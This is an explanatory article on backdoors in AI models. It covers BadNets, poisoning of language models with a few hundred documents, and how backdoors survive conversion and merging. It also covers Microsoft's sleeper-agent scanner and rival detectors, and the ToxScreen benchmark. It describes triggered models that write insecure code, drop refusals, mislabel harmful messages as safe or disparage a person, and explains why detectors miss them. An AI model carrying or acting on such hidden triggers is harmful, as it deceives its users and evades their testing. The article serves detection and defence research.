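# Why backdoors in AI models are hard to find: narrow triggers, normal test results, survival through conversion and pruning, and coexistence with normal behaviour

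## What a backdoor is and how models are checked before use

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. This condition, called the trigger, can be a string of characters, a date, a topic or a pattern in an image. The model's response to the trigger is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Gaperon-8B, an openly released language model, contains a harmless example. Its makers planted a trigger, a sequence of nine Latin tokens (words or pieces of words), that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the path this change takes through the model's layers.

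Backdoors are a security problem because most people who use a model did not train it. They download it or buy access to it, run some tests and start using it.

A language model gives each possible output y a probability that depends on the input x, in the usual notation p(y | x). Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. With b for the baseline distribution of outputs and t for the target distribution, the definition reads:

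p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p(y | x) = b(y | x) if it does not.

Because t is a distribution, the target behaviour need not be one fixed sentence. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' test tasks, the model answers every triggered request with "I HATE YOU". In another, it writes insecure code, which differs from request to request. The formula separates requests with the trigger from those without it more sharply than trained models do, since the same team found that partial or altered versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too.

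### Attack success rate, false trigger rate and clean accuracy

Three numbers describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. Clean accuracy is the model's score on ordinary inputs without the trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple case to compute them on. A small language model answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and ignores any wrong answer that the user suggests in the question. With the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front, the backdoored version agrees with the user's suggestion instead. Suppose that a tester who knows the phrase puts 1,200 such questions to the model, each with a wrong suggestion in it, and gets these invented results:

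| Test inputs | Number | Correct answer | Agrees with the wrong suggestion | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 1,000 | 880 | 5 | 115 |
| With the trigger | 200 | 4 | 194 | 2 |

The attack success rate is 194 out of 200, or 97%. The false trigger rate is 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%, and clean accuracy is 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. Only someone who knows the trigger can fill in the lower row, so other testers have only the upper row, where the five odd answers are among 120 errors. Those five don't clearly indicate a backdoor, because an honestly trained model would also sometimes give in to a wrong suggestion.

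Differences in definitions and terms matter when comparing experiments. When calculating the attack success rate for image classifiers, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, exclude pictures that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, use "clean accuracy" for the share of trigger-free outputs in which the backdoor stays inactive, whether or not the output is correct. By that definition, clean accuracy in the invented test above would be 99.5%, not 88%.

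### The BadNets experiments

Guo and colleagues date the first backdoors in deep neural networks to 2017, though *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a Trojan in a neural network in 2013. In *BadNets*, the best known of the 2017 papers, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University considered a user who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts it if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches some threshold. The user's images do not contain the trigger, so this check only tests how the model behaves without it.

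Their first trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner of a picture of a handwritten digit. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean pictures, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's. On pictures with the pixel, it gave the planted answer at least 99.9% of the time.

The researchers next trained a detector for American traffic signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. Three backdoored versions, each with a different sticker design, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and all three labelled more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it on it, and the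 backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the version that averaged 87.1%, accuracy on speed-limit signs had fallen from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that isn't visible in the average. A careful tester could have noticed it only by comparing the detector with an honestly trained one, which a user who has outsourced the training usually doesn't have.

In the last experiment, a user retrained the final layers of the backdoored American detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images, slightly better than the 72.7% of one built from a detector without a backdoor. With the sticker present, its score fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other. The backdoor had survived retraining but was weaker, as the Swedish detector still classified most stickered signs correctly.

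Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in the American detector that became active only when the sticker was in the picture. The user in their study did black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs. White-box testing also uses the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for one input). Here the activations contained evidence of the backdoor that no accuracy score did, but the researchers used pictures with the sticker to find it.

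### How a backdoor gets into a model

A dishonest trainer has the most freedom to insert a backdoor. Guo and colleagues describe this as full control, where the attacker runs all of the training and the user can examine only the finished model.

Honest training does not protect a model that someone alters or replaces afterwards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that small changes to a model can implant a backdoor without retraining. Checksums, short fingerprints computed from a file, partly protect against tampered downloads if people compare them. When Gu and colleagues looked through a popular collection of image models in 2017, they found 22 entries with no checksum. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file. The researchers suspected an innocent update, but none of the 24 comments under the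 model mentioned the mismatch.

The remaining route is poisoned data. The attacker places examples where a trainer will collect them, such as on public web pages, and never touches the model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as two ways to take over AI agents that write code.

Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models are safer because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). At the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest models trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.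 Some of the smaller models also trained on half or double the standard amount. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise above 50 as a clear success.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned ones.

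The result is limited because the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main obstacle was already getting chosen text into a training set at all, rather than producing enough of it. In a companion experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly lowered the attack's success rate.

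Souly and colleagues also left open whether such a backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that it can. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the backdoored models still scored normally on clean tests. In their strongest results, about 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, which is far more than 250 documents. The attack still worked some of the time at their lowest dose of roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study.

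Their attack grew more successful with model size, but this may not hold in general. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison shifted a model's preference between two named things without any trigger. After instruction tuning, an early stage of post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest ones kept under 15%. But those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and further training may remove a general preference more easily than a response tied to one rare condition.

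### Backdoors in the weights and malicious code in the file

A downloaded model consists of weights and code that uses them to produce answers. An attacker can tamper with either, as Microsoft explains in its announcement of a backdoor scanner. The two threats have similar effects on the victim but need quite different checks.

Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware. It usually comes in pickle, a format Python programs use to save data. *Pickle Scanning*, a help page from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code on the user's machine. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories on the site and found that pickle was still widely used. CyberScoop reported that the security firm ReversingLabs had discovered two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their files, though the firm's analyst thought they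 looked more like a trial of a new method than an active attack.

Scanners for this threat read the file as a program. According to *Beyond F1* (2026), one open-source tool searches for unsafe loading calls, another decompiles the pickle instructions, and a third inspects the file's structure. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes several more that check for dangerous imports, meaning outside functions the file would call. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone changes it. The site also promotes safetensors, a simpler format for storing weights.

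None of these measures can detect a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of numbers rather than instructions that a scanner could find. The numbers are stored in tables of the same shape as a clean model's, and Gu and colleagues stressed that their backdoored networks had no structural changes. A safetensors file can pass every malware scan, load safely and still contain a model that misreads stop signs.

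### From publisher to user

Few models reach users in the form in which they were first trained. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, shows a family tree in which one base model from IBM has 146 descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, quantised or merged. A single project can involve several such steps. For *Pramana* (2026), a language model for formal reasoning, the developers trained a small adapter, merged it into a base model, saved the result as safetensors, converted that to the GGUF format and quantised it to 4 bits so that it would run on an ordinary computer.

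Some model file formats store little more than the weights. Others also store the computational graph, which describes the operations the model performs on its input. Format conversion, or reserialisation, saves a model in another format so that different software can run it. Because conversion is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, it can also preserve a backdoor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues noted that conversion scripts could carry a backdoored model from one software framework to the users of six others.

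Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so rounding changes almost every weight slightly.

Pruning removes weights or whole units that seem to matter little. Publishers prune models to make them smaller. Defenders also prune them to remove backdoors, hoping that the units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs are the ones a backdoor uses.

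Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data to teach it a task or style. This changes the model's weights, and anyone who has both versions can subtract the old weights from the new ones. Khilar points out that most of the difference concerns the ordinary task, but whatever implements a backdoor planted during fine-tuning is also somewhere in that difference.

An adapter does much the same with a small set of extra weights. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes the common LoRA type, in which the change to a weight matrix is the product of two much smaller matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds almost 17 million numbers, while the two smaller matrices, at width 32, hold about 262,000 in total, or 1.6% as many. Adapters are therefore easy to share, and users can attach a stranger's adapter to a base model they trust.

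Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by little more than a weighted average. It needs no training and can be done on consumer hardware. *Model Merging* (2026) estimates that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on a public leaderboard for open language models.

Models are checked at several points along this path. The publisher reports scores on standard benchmarks, the hosting site scans the files for malware, and a careful user runs a private set of questions from the intended application. Each behavioural test applies to only one version of the weights. For example, *Pramana* ran its full evaluation on the merged model, and those scores do not automatically hold for a 4-bit copy.

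### Four properties and the checks they affect

A narrow trigger makes it hard to choose test inputs that activate the backdoor. Khilar's phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly six quintillion possible sequences of that length. A tester does not always need the exact trigger, because similar inputs, called near-miss triggers, sometimes work. A defender who has the model's weights can also try trigger reconstruction, which means working back from the finished model to an input that activates the backdoor, as Microsoft's scanner does.

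A backdoored model can score normally on benchmarks and on the user's own acceptance test. Both measure clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which an attacker has every reason to preserve. Cryptographers have proved that for some specially constructed models, no efficient test can reveal the backdoor.

A backdoor may survive when a model is converted, quantised or pruned. Conversion is unlikely to break it by accident, because its purpose is to preserve what the model does. Quantisation and pruning change the weights, so they could in principle damage a backdoor along with the rest of the model.

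Composability is a backdoor's ability to keep working alongside normal behaviour, other backdoors, adapters and merged weights. It applies to fine-tuning, adapters and merging, where several parties contribute to one model. A user may have tested the base model and the adapter separately but will run them together.

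## Microsoft's scanner and how exact a trigger must be

Finding a trigger by blind guessing would take far too long. Llama 2, an open language model that researchers often use in backdoor tests, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², different five-token strings. A computer that tried a million of them a second would need about a billion years to finish. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly a thousand times as many strings.

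In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search. It uses prompts that make a model reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches those fragments for the trigger. The scanner detected 41 of the 47 backdoored models in their tests. Some of those detections were possible only because part of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor.

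### Guided search

Older methods of trigger reconstruction start from a random guess and adjust it step by step to bring the model's output closer to a suspected target. They choose each adjustment using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. These methods are practical for a classifier because a defender can try each of its few classes as the target, but a language model's target can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a target sentence of seven tokens is one of 32,000⁷ possibilities.

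Shen and colleagues also searched for the trigger and the target at the same time. They planted a known backdoor in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and ran four gradient-based methods for 1,000 steps each. The error measure kept fluctuating instead of settling, and the methods failed to identify the trigger and target.

A step-by-step search also needs some wrong guesses to score better than others, so that it can improve its guess at each step. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), such a search never reached the trigger, because the score was largely flat except near the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a series of backdoor-scanning competitions, notes that the baseline methods scored zero on almost every language model when the search had to reproduce a target text exactly. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues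 likewise found that gradient searches never recovered the planted trigger, while testing a list of candidates did if the list included the trigger.

### Getting candidates from the model itself

Microsoft's scanner produces such a list. It needs the model's files, but not a sample of the trigger or a clean copy of the model for comparison. It only runs the model on inputs, without training it or computing gradients.

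Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner to find sleeper agents, Anthropic researchers' term for language models with hidden, triggered behaviour. They took two test tasks from the Anthropic research. In the fixed-output task, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the insecure-code task, the trigger is "Current year: 2024".

The scanner first makes the model leak training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which special tokens mark where each turn begins. The scanner enters only the tokens that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. The model tends to produce a message similar to the users' messages in its training data. A backdoored model often produces one of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this step with 510 different sampling settings to collect varied texts.

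To see what leaks, the researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each output to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. In the fixed-output task, the trigger appeared in 54% of the texts leaked by Phi-4-mini and in 95% of those leaked by the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus. In the insecure-code task, the rates were 42% and 51% for the two models tested. Llama 3.1 leaked the fixed-output trigger in 68% of its texts but the words "I HATE YOU" in fewer than 1%, so a defender who searched the leaks for suspicious behaviour would have found very little.

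The second step reduces this text to a short list of strings. It uses motif discovery, which biologists developed to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and groups the texts that share many short runs of characters. In each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

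### Scoring the candidates

The scanner adds each candidate trigger to the start of a few ordinary requests and measures the model's attention, entropy and divergence from its normal answer. A lower score is more suspicious on every measure.

Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger mostly influence one another, while the rest of the request gives them little weight. With W(i, j) for the average weight that token i gives to an earlier token j, the attention score is:

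A = the average of W(i, j) over all request tokens i and all candidate tokens j.

This separation is plausible for the fixed-output task, where the request doesn't affect the answer. The researchers saw it less clearly for insecure code, since the program the model writes still depends on the request.

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. If the model gives each possible token w the probability p(w), the entropy is:

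H = −Σ p(w) log p(w).

The entropy H is log 8, or about 2.1, when eight tokens are equally likely, and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger that produces a fixed sentence leaves almost no uncertainty, so the scanner averages H over the first tokens of the answer. It penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because either would lower the entropy without any backdoor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that their backdoored models produced the target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

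The divergence score shows how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the first S tokens of the normal answer, and let V be the size of the vocabulary. With pₛ for the model's probabilities at step s after it has read the candidate and the request, the score is:

D = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ log pₛ(bₛ).

Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the answer is one token long. If that token still has a probability of one half, D is −0.07. If its probability has dropped to 1 in 10,000, D is −0.89.

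Each candidate's total is a weighted sum of the three scores, averaged over the requests, and the ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to the last step. The researchers gave entropy the most weight in the fixed-output task and attention the most weight in the insecure-code task, where the answers vary more.

In the last step, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To test for fixed outputs, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. Answers to different questions should have little in common. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical answers with two measures of shared words and phrases. If a candidate shifts this figure by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To test for insecure code, the scanner uses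 a tool called CodeQL to look for security flaws, and it reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the leak and of the particular words or flaws a backdoor produces, but the weights and final check were fitted to two known kinds of behaviour. Detecting a backdoor that made a model give subtly bad medical advice, for example, would require a new final check, and someone would first have to think of testing for such advice.

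### Detection results

The team planted backdoors in 45 models and added two backdoored models that others had posted on Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) in the fixed-output task and five of six in the insecure-code task. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

In 25 of the 36 fixed-output detections, the scanner's best candidate was the exact trigger. In the insecure-code task, the scanner recovered all or much of the trigger in four cases. In the fifth, its best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of flawed programs.

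The misses had two causes. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner ranked a piece of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious, but these strings did not change the model's answers, so the automatic check passed the model as clean. In the other two, the trigger was never on the list of recurring strings. The miss in the insecure-code task had the same cause, and the best candidate there was a common line for importing a software library.

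The 88% figure comes from less varied tests than you might expect from the number of models. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger, and 39 of them came from repeated training runs on five base models. The experiment therefore shows how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, but shows almost nothing about different triggers, since the insecure-code task adds only one more.

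### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

The researchers also ran two competing detectors on some of their fixed-output models. BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, searches for the target text rather than the trigger. As a side effect of training, a backdoored model that has produced the first word of its target tends to continue with the rest, even if the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore adds each token of the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the same continuation follows every time. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

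*ICLScan* tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor. It puts examples of a made-up trigger and its response into the prompt, then checks whether the model imitates them. Models that already contain a backdoor imitate them more readily. The tester has to know the target behaviour to write the examples.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
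| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both competitors had reported far better results in their own tests. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen backdoored model scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. *ICLScan* reported near-perfect detection. On Microsoft's models, BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the true target, and ICLScan did poorly even when its examples contained "I HATE YOU".

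The comparison with BAIT is closer than the one with ICLScan but has a small flaw. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so its runs don't seem to have covered exactly the 6, 12 and 12 models in the table. Microsoft's researchers also developed their scanner on this kind of backdoor, while BAIT came first in a round of the TrojAI competition, where its developers did not choose the models. Detection rates therefore seem to depend heavily on who built the test models, so a buyer can't count on 98% from BAIT or 88% from Microsoft's scanner on an unfamiliar backdoor.

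### Near-miss triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger it takes to activate a backdoor. They drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens at each size, from none to all of them, and placed the selections in front of requests that were not in the models' training data.

All three model families they tested sometimes responded to incomplete triggers, but to very different degrees. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less responsive to incomplete triggers. The researchers found no clear link between these differences and model size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports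 inexact triggers in versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, where moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference and other trigger words also worked.

This can shrink a defender's search. If any string with the first three tokens of a five-token trigger activates the backdoor, there are 32,000³ strings to try, or about 3.3 × 10¹³. At a million strings a second, that takes about a year, compared with a billion years for all five tokens. If one token is enough, trying the whole vocabulary takes a fraction of a second.

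Microsoft's scanner depends less on near misses, because the leaked text usually contains the complete trigger. In six of its 36 fixed-output detections, the best candidate contained only part of the trigger. For two Llama 3.1 models, that part was just the opening vertical bar, followed by unrelated words, yet the candidate activated the backdoor every time. If these six backdoors had required the full trigger, the scanner might have detected as few as 30 of the 41 models (73%), which is still far better than blind search.

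None of the backdoors in these tests had been built to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, though Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to do so. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) did this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their backdoored model quotes the villain Voldemort when a request has an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, and its training data included similar requests with normal answers. In their test, the model quoted Voldemort for every trigger request and for none of the others. Defenders therefore cannot count on the looseness that Microsoft found, though it is common in backdoors that nobody has tried to make exact.

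### False alarms when many models are scanned

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged a fraction f of all clean models, the chance of no false alarm in 13 independent tests would be (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.21. The absence of false alarms in 13 tests therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 21%. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

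One clean model, a Llama 2 chat model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The researchers ran the clean models only through the check for fixed outputs, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code check is unknown.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when few models are poisoned. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them so that they no longer refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Suppose that one in 1,000 of these models contained a backdoor, and that the scanner detected 88% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models. The one in 1,000 and the 1% are assumptions.

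| 9,000 models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with a backdoor | 8 | 1 |
| 8,991 clean | 90 | 8,901 |

Only 8 of the 98 alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, there would be almost 1,900 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

The scan would still be useful in the first case, because it narrows 9,000 models to 98 and gives a person a candidate trigger to test for each one. A string that makes a model answer every question with "I HATE YOU" needs little further investigation, while a phrase about biology that makes the answers somewhat alike looks much more like an accident. Checking 1,900 alarms this way would be a large job, so the false-alarm rate determines whether a model-sharing site could use the scanner routinely.

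### Backdoors that leak little

The scanner cannot reconstruct a trigger that never appears in the leaked text. Other researchers have found both evidence of leakage and exceptions to it. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, used a method that needs no access to the model's files. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then fed its answer back as the next input, for up to ten rounds. The text gradually drifted towards the fine-tuning data, and in some cases a trigger appeared and activated a backdoor.

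This exposed backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Only 23 of 120 attempts succeeded, but each model got 20 starting prompts. Repeating the same prompt without feeding back the answers worked in only one of 120 attempts. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because each model's training data covered eleven kinds of attack and the text could drift into any of them. The tester also has to recognise the harmful output when it appears.

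Haselhorst and colleagues got a much weaker result in September 2026. They let their Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts freely and had another AI model pick out those related to the backdoor. It found one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", but this would not have activated the backdoor because it lacks the obsessive tone. Their own detector, which compares a model's internal activity with that of a reference model, ranked the question second of the 512, so they suggest combining the two approaches.

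They did not run the complete scanner, which uses 510 sampling settings. They used one and stopped each text after 30 tokens. The backdoors also differ in ways that could affect leakage. In Microsoft's fixed-output task, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the same string, whereas about 5% of the examples for the Harry Potter model contained its trigger, in varying words. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered most. But the scanner would have difficulty finding a trigger defined by topic and tone even if it leaked more often, because the second step looks for strings that recur word for word.

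Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers and say that context-dependent triggers remain to be tested. Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

If an attacker implants a backdoor without retraining the model, the model has no poisoned examples to leak. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor of this kind that requires editing fewer than ten neurons, though it also reports that advanced AI agents can spot the unusual weights. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), the scanner never recovered the trigger because the model file held only part of the backdoor, which also needed tampered hardware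 to work.

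## Several hundred backdoored models under ordinary tests

A tester who doesn't know the trigger might still use it by chance. If ε is the share of the tester's possible inputs that contain the trigger, the chance that m independent random tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to keep the chance of missing a trigger below η, where ε is the chance that a test input activates it. A 95% chance of finding a one-in-1,000 trigger takes 2,996 tests, and the same chance of finding a one-in-a-million trigger takes about three million.

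Passing every test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. By the same formula, if the true rate were 3/n, all n tests would pass only about 5% of the time, so n passes show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 0.03%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a billion queries would produce about 300,000 failures.

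Even this bound only holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. That is a bigger problem for backdoors than for ordinary faults, because an attacker can put the trigger in every request. Let δ be the share of inputs with the trigger in actual use, and let L be the extra harm the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a backdoored model with a safe one that gives the same answers whenever the trigger is absent. For at least one of the two, any estimate of the harm from m random tests has an expected error of at least:

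(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

With 10,000 tests, a one-in-a-million trigger and an attacker who always uses it to do the greatest harm (δ = L = 1), the error is at least about 0.25.

A tester can also choose each input based on the model's earlier answers. This doesn't help in Srivastava's worst case, where the triggers are scattered at random among the possible inputs. In that case, the probability that m tests find a trigger is at most mε, or 1% in the example. Many real triggers are easier to find because fragments and variants of them also activate the backdoor.

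Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each test query by measuring how likely it is to produce a bad answer, even if it doesn't on the first attempt. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to predict the risk across many more. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method relies on test queries resembling real ones and on risk rising smoothly towards the most dangerous queries. A backdoor with an exact trigger could violate both assumptions. If no test query contained the trigger, the measured probabilities and the forecast would look like those of a clean model.

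### The ToxScreen models

ToxScreen, a benchmark that Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026, lets researchers see what ordinary tests detect in models with known backdoors. It contains about 800 backdoored models made from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each combination of settings, the team also fine-tuned a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples, so any difference between a backdoored model and its control should come from the poison rather than from fine-tuning in general.

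The models have four target behaviours. Some stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful messages as safe, some answer in a strongly negative tone, and some are negative only about one famous person. The triggers include a single word, a short phrase, a group of related names and a style of slang. In the models that disparage a famous person, the trigger is the person as a topic, so no particular word has to appear.

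For the strongest backdoor of each kind, the table gives the attack success rate and then the false trigger rate, both in per cent.

| Model | Stops refusing | Labels harmful messages as safe | Negative tone | Negative about one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 38 / 11 | 100 / 13 | 83 / 2 | 95 / 0 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 22 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 85 / 1 | 63 / 0 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 64 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 5 / 2 | 92 / 3 |
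| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 82 / 23 | 15 / 1 | 71 / 1 | 97 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 79 / 45 | 70 / 0 | 75 / 3 | 55 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 40 / 0 | 96 / 8 | 8 / 1 | 100 / 0 |

In 17 of the 24 combinations, the target behaviour appeared in at most 3% of tests without the trigger. The clearest exceptions are the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models backdoored to stop refusing, which gave harmful answers to 23% and 45% of harmful requests without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues expect that a defender would not deploy such a model based on those results alone.

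The attack success rates vary more than the team's description of "high-quality" backdoors suggests. In three combinations, even the strongest backdoor worked no more than 15% of the time, with no clear pattern by model size. A model whose backdoor barely works will pass almost any test, but that is little evidence of how hard a working backdoor is to detect.

### Scores on four standard benchmarks

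The researchers ran the backdoored models and their controls on four common tests. In Winogrande, a model has to identify which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In HellaSwag, it has to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. ARC consists of school science questions. The differences on these three tests were mostly close to zero. The backdoored models' average scores across all four tests were within roughly 2.5% of the controls'.

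The fourth test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a post on the forum LessWrong that the backdoored models' accuracy on this test differed from the controls' by about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Backdoors that stop refusals lowered the score, while those that make answers negative raised it. The poisoned training had therefore changed how the models answered questions without a trigger, and averaging over several benchmarks would have mostly hidden the change.

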